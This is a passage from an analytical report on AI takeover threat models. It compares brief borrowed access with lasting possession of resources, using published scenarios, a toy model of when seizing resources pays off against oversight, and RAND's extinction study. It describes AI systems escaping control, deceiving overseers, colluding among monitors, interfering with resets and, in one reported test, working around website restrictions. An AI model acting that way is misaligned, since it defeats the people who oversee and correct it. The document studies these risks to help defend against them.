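The main objection to this view is that disasters of this kind stay local. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that spare capacity, alternative suppliers and emergency services often contain a failure. Anyone who predicts that a failure will spread worldwide has to explain how it spreads and why these safeguards don't stop it. If an AI had to do the damage separately in every country, it would need access almost everywhere. Acquiring that much access looks a lot like the gradual gathering of resources that the possession view describes.

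On this view, brief access is enough because some harms grow without further help from whoever started them. An infectious disease can spread from a single release. The omicron variant of Covid-19 infected half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Failures in essential services can also spread. A power cut can disrupt communications, which slows repair crews and prolongs the outage. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models in which networks that depend on one another fail more easily than each would alone, but caution that these models do not establish a path to extinction or permanent collapse.

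Other harms grow because people or machines respond to them. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not pass it on. The system had malfunctioned. Hendrycks and colleagues think a Soviet counterstrike would have been likely if he had reported the warning as genuine. The system could not launch missiles itself, but the people who could were prepared to act on its warnings.

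Hendrycks and colleagues worry that countries will automate their retaliation, so that a single error sets off a "flash war" of attacks and counterattacks too quick for anyone to interrupt. Faster defences may therefore not fully make up for faster threats. An automatic response can stop an attack before a person could, but it can also turn a false alarm into a real attack on another country, whose own defences then respond.

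Both ways of spreading leave people some chance to intervene after withdrawing the AI's access would no longer help. A harm that depends on other people's responses will stop if they decide not to respond, as Petrov did. A disease takes time to travel, which gives people time to isolate the sick and develop treatments. A brief action can therefore cause a global catastrophe only if it happens before access is withdrawn and these defences then fail to contain the harm.

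## Views on which access turns into lasting control

Some people reject the choice between lasting control and brief access because they expect brief access to lead to lasting control. An AI system with a few hours of unsupervised access could use them to get more access rather than to cause destruction, and continue until people could no longer take all of it back. Or it might never have to seize anything, because the people who lent it access came to depend on it and never withdrew that access.

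### From a borrowed channel to independence

Yudkowsky claimed in 2022 that a powerful enough system with even a modest channel to the outside world would have little trouble building overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". An internet connection would be enough, and conversation with people who act on what the system tells them might be too. The system would then have technology that could power and copy itself without relying on people for electricity, chips or labour.

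In Yudkowsky's scenario, the system starts with nothing and uses a borrowed channel to acquire something nobody can take away. It kills everyone only once it has everything it needs, so brief access alone is not enough in this scenario. This order also avoids the problem AI Impacts raised, of an AI that dooms itself by killing the people who keep it running.

The outcome then depends on whether the system could finish building before people closed the channel. Yudkowsky expects events to move too fast for people to react comfortably. His example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But AlphaZero had the complete rules of Go, and each practice game required only computing time. A system building something new has to learn how the physical world behaves, and some of that involves waiting.

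Yudkowsky also doubts that people would get better at revoking access with practice. A company that closes an account too slowly will normally act faster the next time. But if the first failure kills everyone, nobody can learn from it, so developers have to make the system safe on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try".

### Three stories about losing control

Three recent fictional scenarios give dates for when an AI's access to resources becomes lasting control, but the dates differ considerably.

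*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company whose AI systems do most of its research. In October 2027 a committee of company and government representatives hears evidence that the newest system is working against its developers, and votes 6–4 to keep using it. By December its successor is becoming a trusted adviser to senior officials. The successor could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still "pull the plug", so it continues to make itself useful. In retrospect, the scenario concludes, December was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

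No computer changes hands that month. In 2028 the system still needs permission for major decisions, which officials almost always give. People build factories under its direction, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one. Under international monitoring, the Americans replace the chips running their old system. This withdraws access about as completely as possible, but it achieves nothing because the old systems helped design the new one to share their aims. The new system kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years after people lost their last real chance to stop it.

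The chip replacement shows that withdrawing one system's access does little good if its principal gives the same access to a successor with the same goals.

In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, people lose control earlier and for a more technical reason. Around March 2026, an AI system secretly gains control of its developer's machines. It estimates that if the developer found out, fixing the problem would take nearly six months of human work. The developer's closest American rivals are four months behind, so the system expects the company to leave the problem unfixed rather than lose its lead. The system now in effect possesses machines that the company still owns. It then gathers computing power elsewhere, equivalent to about 10,000 advanced AI chips. Clymer writes at this point that humanity has already lost, though open conflict is still months away. By January 2027,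 3% of the world's people are alive.

The third story comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the system in the story makes independence its first priority once businesses start using it. It obtains a copy of itself and 2,000 chips that its developer doesn't monitor, one per cent of the number the developer had used to test it. But it still needs human infrastructure for years. It causes a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within six months, but it takes care to preserve the technology it depends on, and robots gradually replace the workers who die. It becomes superintelligent and builds its own industry only about three years after leaving the laboratory.

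An AI can have computers that nobody can switch off long before it has the industry to keep them running. The systems in Clymer's story and in the book get such computers within months, but robots do not outnumber human workers in Clymer's story until 2031. An escaped system still needs things that people could deny it if they knew it was there.

In the essay on the date of AI takeover, Kokotajlo had argued that control can be lost before the result is visible, using "point of no return" in its broader sense. One example is a superhuman system that its developers still keep confined. Nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to. Kokotajlo considers the outcome settled at that point, even though conquest might take years. In another example, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that slowing their development is politically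 impossible. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that governments cannot take the danger seriously.

Kokotajlo considers the decisive moment to be when people can no longer agree to withdraw access, even though they still have the technical means to do so. The systems in these examples need not possess anything at that point. The moment is very hard to identify because doing so requires forecasting what rivals and voters will do. People who wrongly believed it had passed might stop trying to reach agreement. Kokotajlo allows that people could lose this ability over several years and may have already begun to lose it.

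### What the stories can and can't show

These scenarios illustrate how control might be lost but are not evidence that it will be. Clymer says the story is "not a prediction" and that its guesses about how such a conflict would go are probably wildly off. Kokotajlo and colleagues did try to forecast, but they call much of the result guesswork. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Resources for Part II*, on their book's website, that each choice in a story may seem plausible while the whole sequence is very unlikely. If a scenario needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is about 11%.

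Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it, because many routes may lead to the same outcome. This is true of some things, such as chess, where a novice will almost certainly lose to a champion though nobody can predict the order in which the pieces will be captured. But a story can't show that AI is like this, because its writer chooses the ending. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, where they say the case has to rest on the arguments in the first part of the book.

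The timings in the Sable story are also not meant as estimates. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they made the middle of the story especially slow so that readers could follow it, and that the story could have jumped straight from the laboratory to superintelligence. Sable's long dependence on human infrastructure is therefore partly a narrative choice.

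Agreement among the scenarios is weaker evidence than it might seem, because their writers know one another's work. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and another *AI 2027* writer for conversations that inspired the story. *AI 2027* also has a second ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 the other way. The company cuts the links between copies of the suspect system, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts them down. In this scenario, access is therefore still revocable in October 2027, and the outcome depends on the votes of two committee members.

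### How much time physical work would buy

A system that can copy software quickly still can't copy a chip factory. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, a post on LessWrong, lists what automated production would require. It would need at least robots and chips, which in turn depend on chip plants, refined silicon, machine tools, a lot of energy, and roads and bridges. Thinking faster shortens only part of this work. Suppose a project takes people ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments and construction. A system that thought a thousand times faster would finish in a year and about three days. Thinking a million times faster would save only about three more days. The AI in Clymer's story works at about a thousand times the speed of human experts, and slow experiments are still its biggest constraint.

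This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's claim, because a system that has to wait could be discovered while it still depends on machines, suppliers and workers that people can withdraw.

One reply is that a system wouldn't have to start from nothing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a powerful AI that has no body but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and can also give directions to people. Holden Karnofsky gives another reply in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, arguing that AI systems no cleverer than people could quickly come to rival humanity in population and resources. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should be worried about them even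 though they would have no bodies here.

Both replies explain how a system could get physical work done without owning a factory, but not how it could do so quickly or in secret. Other people can also still take away hired workers and rented equipment.

*AI 2027* contains a better answer. In its scenario, people watch the robot factories go up, expect to profit from them, and waive the regulations that would slow them down. Physical bottlenecks delay the AI by a couple of years, but nobody uses that time to stop it. Delay protects people only if they notice the danger and are willing to act. It therefore protects them most against a secret build-up like the one in Clymer's story, and hardly at all against one they welcome.

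Nobody knows how long the delay would be. Epoch AI complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that almost no one is working out how long an advanced AI would need to develop particular physical technologies. Full independence would require more than those technologies. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra explains that a self-sufficient AI population would need mines, factories and chip plants, and robots to operate them. Even if AI systems could not run such an economy, they may not need to while people keep supplying them.

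### Access that nobody withdraws

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world in which people go on lending access indefinitely. It starts by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human work. That need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on what they earn, account for around 70% of spending. Governments depend on taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order.

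If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose much of their leverage over government, even if they kept all their legal rights. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their governments rely less on taxing citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position, and it might also have automated police that never refused an order.

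Competition makes it hard for any one organisation to restrain its use of AI. Suppose two firms start out the same size. One has people check its AI systems' decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other skips the checks and grows by 20%. After twenty years the second firm is nearly six times as large as the first. This assumes that unchecked decisions never lead to an expensive disaster and that no regulator requires both firms to do the checking. If those assumptions hold, the careful firm can close its AI systems' accounts at any time, but this will hardly affect an economy in which its rivals keep theirs open. AI systems' total access may therefore be irrevocable even though each firm can revoke the access it granted.

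Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power even if each AI system does what its user and developer want, and he doubts that humanity would survive long afterwards. *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes losing influence relative to AI systems, which is compatible with high incomes, from losing the ability to meet basic needs. People might be rich for much of the process, and their wealth could hide the danger of the second loss.

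Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Machine learning is good at getting people what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, a city can measure how quickly its complaints office closes a case more easily than whether the office solved the problem. As AI systems get better at pursuing such measurements, people could gradually lose the things they care about without any dramatic event. Christiano calls this a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He also warns that training may produce systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

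Christiano's (2023) talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* explains how a long series of small steps could end in a sudden takeover. In this scenario, AI systems run factories and data centres, write most software and make most trades. Events have become too fast and complicated for people to follow, so AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A system that misbehaves alone poses little danger because the others will oppose it or raise the alarm, and as long as each system expects this, all of them behave. But if each came to expect the others to join a revolt, joining would become the sensible choice for all of them. A war or another shock that weakened human control could cause the change from good behaviour to revolt.

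Correcting smaller failures might not prevent this. A system penalised for breaking a server may learn not to do harm, or it may learn to avoid only the harm that people can penalise, and wait for an opportunity too large for them to correct. Christiano didn't know which of these a system would learn, and put the chance of outcomes like these at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. Christiano also thinks that in good futures AI systems will be able to take over if they act together, but won't want to.

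Once people depend on such systems, reversing course becomes difficult. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, with no alternative to it, and that it could clearly stop them. In time they could no longer reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including AI systems, would oppose the reversal. This counts as lasting control even if nobody ever seized anything.

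### Whether people could still change course

A slow decline gives people years to object, but Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this opposition. Jedlička examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. In both, society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually treated new technologies. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

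Beliefs about AI could also change events, even if they are false. A rumour that a sound bank is failing can bring it down, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could produce movements and laws strong enough to prevent that loss. Jedlička therefore expects the path to branch, reverse or jump, and doubts that anyone can project it from present trends.

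People would also have practical ways to resist. Shareholders can replace directors, and a large majority of legislators can usually pass a law they care about. If some AI systems gave honest advice, shareholders and legislators could ask them who was gaining influence and what to do about it. A decline in human influence is much less frightening if the people who still have the authority to stop it can see it happening.

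*Gradual Disempowerment* considers people who notice they are losing their place in the economy and try to use the state or culture to protect it. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI would spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion. Some remedies could also make people more dependent. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them, rather than on wages.

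A LessWrong commenter defending the argument in *Also very rough response* questions whether the formal power of shareholders and legislators will keep giving them real power. The British Crown shows that an office can outlive its power, since much is done in the name of a King who decides very little of it. But the Crown's power passed to other people, who wanted it and organised to get it, and Jedlička says the gradual accounts neglect this sort of conflict.

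Jedlička convincingly challenges the idea that a smooth decline is the natural course of events, but doesn't show that people would win. They might resist only after losing the means to do so effectively, so much depends on whether their alarm about AI grows faster than their dependence on it. Jedlička also warns that conflict over AI might itself be among the worst disruptions.

People could track society's dependence on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests measuring AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money they spend without supervision. A direct test of lasting control would also measure how long a hospital, a bank or a ministry could keep working after its AI systems were switched off, and how long it would need to replace them with people.

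## How the value of possession depends on speed and irreversibility

People who hold the two main views disagree partly because they have different actions in mind. A ten-year project needs much more secure access than an action that takes an hour. The simple model below, made up for this report, illustrates how much possession adds in each case. Its rates are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real system.

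### A model with two rates

Suppose an AI system has a plan that takes time T to reach its point of no return. The plan succeeds if the system keeps its access until then and fails otherwise. The system loses borrowed access at a constant rate λ and possessed resources at a lower constant rate μ, which is above zero because people may eventually recover even well-defended machines. The plan's chance of success is e^(−λT) with borrowed access and e^(−μT) with possession, so possession raises it by e^(−μT) − e^(−λT).

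If the rate is constant, access that has lasted a week is as likely to end in the next hour as access granted this morning. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* compares this to radioactive decay, in which an atom has the same chance of decaying at every moment, however old it is. According to the *Exponential* page of NIST's engineering handbook, the average lifetime is 1/λ and the median is about 0.69/λ. If λ is 1 per day, borrowed access lasts a day on average, and half the time it ends within 17 hours. If μ is 1 per year, possession lasts a year on average.

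| Time to the point of no return | Chance with borrowed access | Chance with possession | What possession adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.96 | 0.9999 | 0.04 |
| 1 day | 0.37 | 0.997 | 0.63 |
| 5.9 days | 0.003 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 30 days | practically 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 year | practically 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10 years | practically 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Possession adds almost nothing to the one-hour plan, because borrowed access would probably have lasted an hour anyway. It adds most to a plan that takes about six days, by which time borrowed access has almost certainly gone but possession has hardly been at risk. The exact peak is at T = ln(λ/μ)/(λ−μ). Before that point, each extra hour the plan takes lowers a borrower's chances more than an owner's. After it, the owner loses more, because the borrower's chances are already close to zero.

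At 30 days, possession turns a hopeless plan into one that is likely to succeed, though the owner now has an 8% risk of losing its resources too early. At ten years, possession adds almost nothing because both plans fail, whereas in the one-hour case both succeed. Possession that lasts a year on average is not lasting control for a ten-year plan. To have a 90% chance of keeping its resources for a century, a system would need to reduce μ to about one in 950 per year.

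Whether a plan counts as fast depends on how quickly people withdraw access. If they took a minute on average, the one-hour plan would almost certainly fail without possession. At the rates in the table, that plan has a 96% chance of success, and cutting this to 1% would require reducing the average time to withdrawal from a day to 13 minutes.

The model accounts for irreversibility through T, the length of time for which an actor needs access to resources. For the forest fire, T is a few minutes, however long the trees burn. A sender of false messages needs access for as long as the messages must continue. An AI ruling people who would overthrow it if they could must keep its resources for as long as it intends to rule.

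### When it pays to take possession first

A system that starts with borrowed access can be cut off while it tries to acquire possession. Suppose acquiring possession takes time A, and the system's plan then takes time T. If the system loses access at rate λ while borrowing and at rate μ once it has possession, its chance of success is e^(−λA) × e^(−μT), compared with e^(−λT) if it goes straight ahead with borrowed access. Taking possession first improves its chance only if A < T(1−μ/λ).

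With the rates in the table, μ/λ is 1/365, so possession is worth having if acquiring it takes less than 364/365 of the plan's length. For a one-hour plan, the limit is about 59 minutes and 50 seconds. If possession were only twice as secure as borrowed access, the limit would be half the plan's length.

Meeting this condition does not make success likely. For a 30-day plan, a system that could take possession in six hours would have a 72% chance of success overall. The chance would fall to 34% if it needed a day, and to about one in 24,000 if it needed ten days. Ten days is well within the limit, and taking possession would still give the system a far better chance than going straight ahead, but almost every such attempt would fail. People can therefore be fairly safe from slow plans even if possession is attainable, provided that it takes several times as long as they need to notice and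 respond.

### An actor that has to survive afterwards

So far the actor has needed nothing after the point of no return. That fits a system with a short-term goal, or one carrying out the wishes of a person who wants destruction. A system with a long-term goal has to keep running, so suppose it also needs its access for a further time S. The chances become e^(−λ(T+S)) and e^(−μ(T+S)).

If the system in the one-hour plan also needed 30 days of secure access afterwards, its chance of achieving its aim with borrowed access would fall from 96% to practically zero. With possession, it would still be 92%. Possession would then add 92 percentage points instead of 4, even though the harmful action would be just as fast.

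This gives a far-sighted system a strong reason to wait until it has possession, but it does not make the action any harder. A system that doesn't care about surviving, or wrongly thinks its access will last, still has a 96% chance of doing the harm.

A fast actor might also strike first and take possession afterwards. If that takes six hours, its chance is 69%, compared with 72% for taking possession first. The order hardly matters in the model, but it probably matters a great deal in reality because the strike would change the rates. If the survivors withdrew access within an hour on average, the 69% chance would fall to about 0.2%. If the strike left nobody able to withdraw access, the main danger to the system would be machine breakdowns, which raises the separate question of whether an AI could outlast the people it harms.

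### Where constant rates mislead

NIST recommends the constant-rate model for the long middle part of a machine's life, after early faults have shown up and before the parts wear out. An AI system's access may have no such period, because people are much more likely to withdraw it once they can see something wrong.

NIST suggests approximating a changing rate by joining periods with different constant rates. Suppose a system prepares in secret for ten days, at a loss rate of one per hundred days, and then acts openly, at a rate of five per day. If the open part takes an hour, the plan has a 73% chance of success. If it takes a day, the chance is 0.6%. The ten days of preparation reduce the chance of success only slightly in either case, so the time between becoming visible and reaching the point of no return matters most.

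The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, advises people who guard nuclear sites to estimate the chance of detecting an intruder early enough to interrupt the act before it is complete. Even a reliable alarm does not count if it sounds too late. The agency also advises judging a site by the route on which interruption is least likely, because the site's average performance is a poor guide to how it would fare against an intruder who can choose where to go. An AI system that could choose among several plans would call for the same caution.

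Seizing resources may be the most visible step in a plan. If the system loses access at ten times the usual rate while it takes possession, it has to finish in a tenth of the time for the attempt to be worthwhile. Seizing resources may also carry a risk that does not depend on time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction that it traces to Bostrom. A *state risk* builds up for as long as a situation lasts, like the risk of an asteroid impact. A *step risk* comes from a change of situation, and its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes. The term λT includes only the state risk.

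Suppose that taking possession is instantaneous but carries a 30% chance of immediate discovery and shutdown. Taking possession would then cut the system's chance of success on a one-hour plan from 96% to 70%. At the rates in the table, possession would be worth taking only for plans longer than about eight and a half hours. The risk of discovery strengthens the case that a fast actor would not take possession, but it also makes slow plans less likely to succeed.

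The withdrawal rate may also appear to fall over time because oversight is uneven. A company's staff might check half its agents' accounts ten times a day on average and the other half once every ten days, always closing any misused account they check. A misused account would then have a 45% chance of lasting a day, with nearly all of that chance coming from the neglected half. If every account were instead checked at the average rate, about five times a day, the chance would be 0.6%. An average withdrawal rate can therefore make people look much safer from slow plans than they are.

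In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a similar error in a related model. Ord had suggested that AI agents fail at long tasks at a constant rate, but he abandoned this view in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate of every model tested declined as the task went on. The access model leaves out these failures by the agents themselves because it assumes that a system with enough time will succeed. If a system had a 50% chance of carrying out its plan competently, every figure in the table would be halved, including the amount that possession adds.

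Ord's correction also gives reason to be cautious about estimates for extreme cases. Hamilton compared two curves that fit the data about equally well, but one curve's estimate of the task length that agents complete 99% of the time was a twentieth of the other's. Likewise, the access model's figures for very short and very long plans depend most on the assumption of a constant rate.

The model also describes a single attempt. Repeated attempts could substitute for possession if they were independent, since fifty attempts with a 4% chance of success each would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. But attempts are rarely independent, because people who discover one may withdraw access from every system of the same kind. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations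 after finding that its AI model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. These incidents were nothing like attempts at a catastrophe, but the company responded by withdrawing access from far more runs than had misbehaved. The link between attempts can also favour the AI, because people who miss a kind of misuse once will probably miss it again when another copy of the same system does it.

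Finally, some access ends at a fixed time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI research agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Its developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive a paper and then reset the whole data centre. If nobody intervenes earlier, possession adds nothing to a plan that fits into those 12 hours but is necessary for a longer one, so its value rises abruptly at that point instead of following the model's smooth curve.

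A reset therefore protects very well against slow plans, provided it ends them. Buhl and colleagues warn that the system might interfere with the reset. Separate runs might also coordinate without communicating, because they share the same underlying system and may arrive at the same plan. Harmful actions could then add up across runs, and the effective deadline would be much later than 12 hours.

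### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In Christiano's low-stakes setting, only an AI's average behaviour over many decisions matters. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers can collect examples and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Retraining changes what the system does with its access instead of removing it, but like revocation, it has to happen before the damage becomes irreversible.

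The formal definition uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can matter. For any decision, the best and worst things the AI could do differ in expected value by at most ρ, assuming that it behaves well from then on. The second, k, is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Developers must be able to train the system on everything up to a given decision before it makes the decision k places later.

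If an AI system can make about k bad decisions before retraining corrects it, and each can lose at most ρ, then the product ρk measures the exposure. For example, if a shop uses an AI to approve refunds of up to £50 and retrains it every 200 decisions, the shop can lose at most £10,000 before it corrects a new fault. If the shop also lets the AI make payments from an account holding £5 million, ρ rises to £5 million, and the whole amount is exposed even if the shop retrains the AI after every decision. This is true even if the AI has never made such a payment, because ρ depends on the worst thing its permissions allow.

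Because k is the delay counted in decisions, it also accounts for the danger of speed. If a faster version of the AI makes a hundred times as many decisions an hour, and retraining still takes a week, k is a hundred times larger.

Christiano wants the AI's total shortfall over N decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, to be at most a constant times ρk√N. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the shortfall, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks. The limit is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for simple learning problems. Nobody has a similar proof for neural networks, though Christiano thinks it reasonable to expect them to behave similarly.

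The two main views concern different quantities. Brief access is enough for a catastrophe when ρ is very large, because the harm is done before any retraining. Possession makes k very large, because nobody can retrain a system on machines they can't reach. Christiano's setting excludes both cases, since it requires that AI systems can't seize resources or corrupt their own training quickly.

Ordinary learning theory offers little help when a single decision can be fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of it assumes no single mistake is too harmful, and that most of its methods try every option to see what works. They instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A system that is 99.9% safe at every step has a high average but only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps.

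"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, a system that learns to avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It also proves that if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the system can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. This is encouraging for systems that ask for help when they should, but it offers no protection against a system that hides what it is doing.

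Buhl and colleagues show how developers might use the low-stakes condition in practice. Under their argument, the research agent can take some bad actions, provided that serious sabotage requires a certain number of them and the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being bad. If these errors are independent, sabotage that needs twenty bad actions is extremely unlikely, but if one is enough, the chance is about 63% in every run.

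Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably operate in such settings. They hope developers can instead use earlier systems, under careful restrictions, to research how to make later ones safe.

### Low stakes and slow decline

A low-stakes setting can still end badly. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. No single decision matters much, and people have plenty of time to retrain the AI. But if they can't understand what it is doing, the situation can get steadily worse through steps that each look harmless. Retraining corrects only the mistakes that people recognise, so the time to respond that a small ρk gives them helps only if they notice the problem.

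Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a related distinction between decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event ends or permanently limits humanity's prospects, and accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually treat these smaller harms as ethical or social problems, and might never withdraw an AI's access because of them.

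In the model, borrowed access is useless for causing a slow decline only if people are fairly likely to withdraw it. If the withdrawal rate λ were 1% per year, borrowed access would have a 74% chance of lasting thirty years. Possession would then raise the chance of completing a thirty-year plan by at most 0.26. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of human leverage that could make the rate that low, because institutions that ran on AI labour might survive even if they failed to meet basic human needs.

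Jedlička's criticism of these scenarios is, in effect, that λ would rise as the decline became visible. But the social responses Jedlička lists could raise or lower λ. They include attachment, which would make people reluctant to give up AI systems they had grown fond of, and reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom.

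## Whether one fast action can do irreversible harm on a global scale

Brief access can cause a global catastrophe only if some action is fast, irreversible and global. The Germanwings crash was fast and irreversible, but it destroyed only one aircraft. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether an AI could cause the most extreme global catastrophe, the death of every human being.

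### What RAND found

The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that disproving this would mean AI might pose a real risk of extinction. The team considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and excluded any disaster that left survivors, even if society collapsed.

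The first scenario was nuclear war. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads. The team judged that some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and resulting cold even if an AI launched every warhead. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The second was a deliberately caused pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought such a pandemic might kill an even larger share, but the AI would also have to reach the communities that would cut themselves off. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, the team could not determine whether this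 was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

The figure of 800,000 assumes that everyone catches the disease, so it is too low if some communities isolate themselves in time. But random survivors would be thinly spread, with only about a hundred in a city of a million. The few thousand people who restart the species would more plausibly come from an island or a remote valley that the disease never reached.

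The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change, even if an AI sped it up, would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But some gases warm the planet far more powerfully than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team judged that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, would leave nowhere habitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said AI's role in causing it is unclear.

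Three scenarios cannot confirm a claim about all possible scenarios, and the team says that one of the three may be a counterexample. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because a scenario that would probably kill everyone but leaves some doubt does not count against it. The study gives good reason to think that extinction by these means would be very hard to bring about, but much less reason to think that AI couldn't do it. Vermeer accepts that the idea of AI causing extinction is "not absurd".

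### The four requirements

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It must have extinction as its objective.
2. It must control the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It must be able to persuade or deceive people, and hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It must be able to keep operating without people to maintain it.

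The first requirement excludes accidents. A malfunctioning system might start a disaster, but the team did not think any of its scenarios could end in extinction unless somebody intended it. However, Vermeer allows that people could build an AI with all four attributes, perhaps unintentionally.

People could lend an AI what it needs to meet the second requirement, at least for a while. The fourth is different because, as Vermeer explains, the AI would have to take further action to reach the remaining survivors even after society started to collapse. By then nobody would need to withdraw its access. AI Impacts argued that the AI's machines would fail without people to run them, unless the AI could run them itself.

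Follow-up actions also delay the point of no return. Suppose an AI needs an hour to start a pandemic and five years to reach the communities that escaped it. If possession lasts a year on average, as assumed earlier, even an AI that possessed its machines would have less than a 1% chance of keeping them for those five years. If extinction requires such follow-up, it requires longer control than almost anything else an AI might attempt. This supports those who expect an AI to gain control first, including the Existential Risk Observatory in its reply to RAND.

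The heating scenario fits this pattern less well. According to The Sociable, the minimum capabilities the study gives for it are large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction. The list omits the ability to survive without people, presumably because the gases would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped. Here the AI needs lasting access to set off the harm, whereas in a pandemic it needs that access afterwards, to reach the survivors. For illustration, a secret industry that made ten million tonnes of gas a year would take thirty years to make 300 million. An AI could use borrowed factories for this only if, in all that time, nobody took them back or noticed what they were making.

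### Starting a harm and stopping it

In each scenario, the time needed to trigger the harm differs greatly from the time it takes to unfold. The entries below are rough judgements, not RAND's findings, and they exclude any time an AI would need to get into a position to act.

| Scenario | Time to trigger | Time for the harm to unfold | Chance of stopping it midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Minutes to hours | Hours for the explosions, years for any famine | Very low for missiles in flight, better for later exchanges and famine |
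| Deliberate pandemic | Possibly hours | Months to years | Low for the first wave, good for communities that isolate themselves |
| Extreme heating | Probably years | Decades or longer | High during production, low once enough gas is in the air |

The omitted time, which an AI would need to gain access, matters most for nuclear war. RAND considered the possibility that a government deliberately gives AI a role in its decisions about nuclear weapons. Such an AI would already have dangerous, though revocable, access and would not need to gather any resources. Without such a role, an AI might need years to gain that access, or might never gain it.

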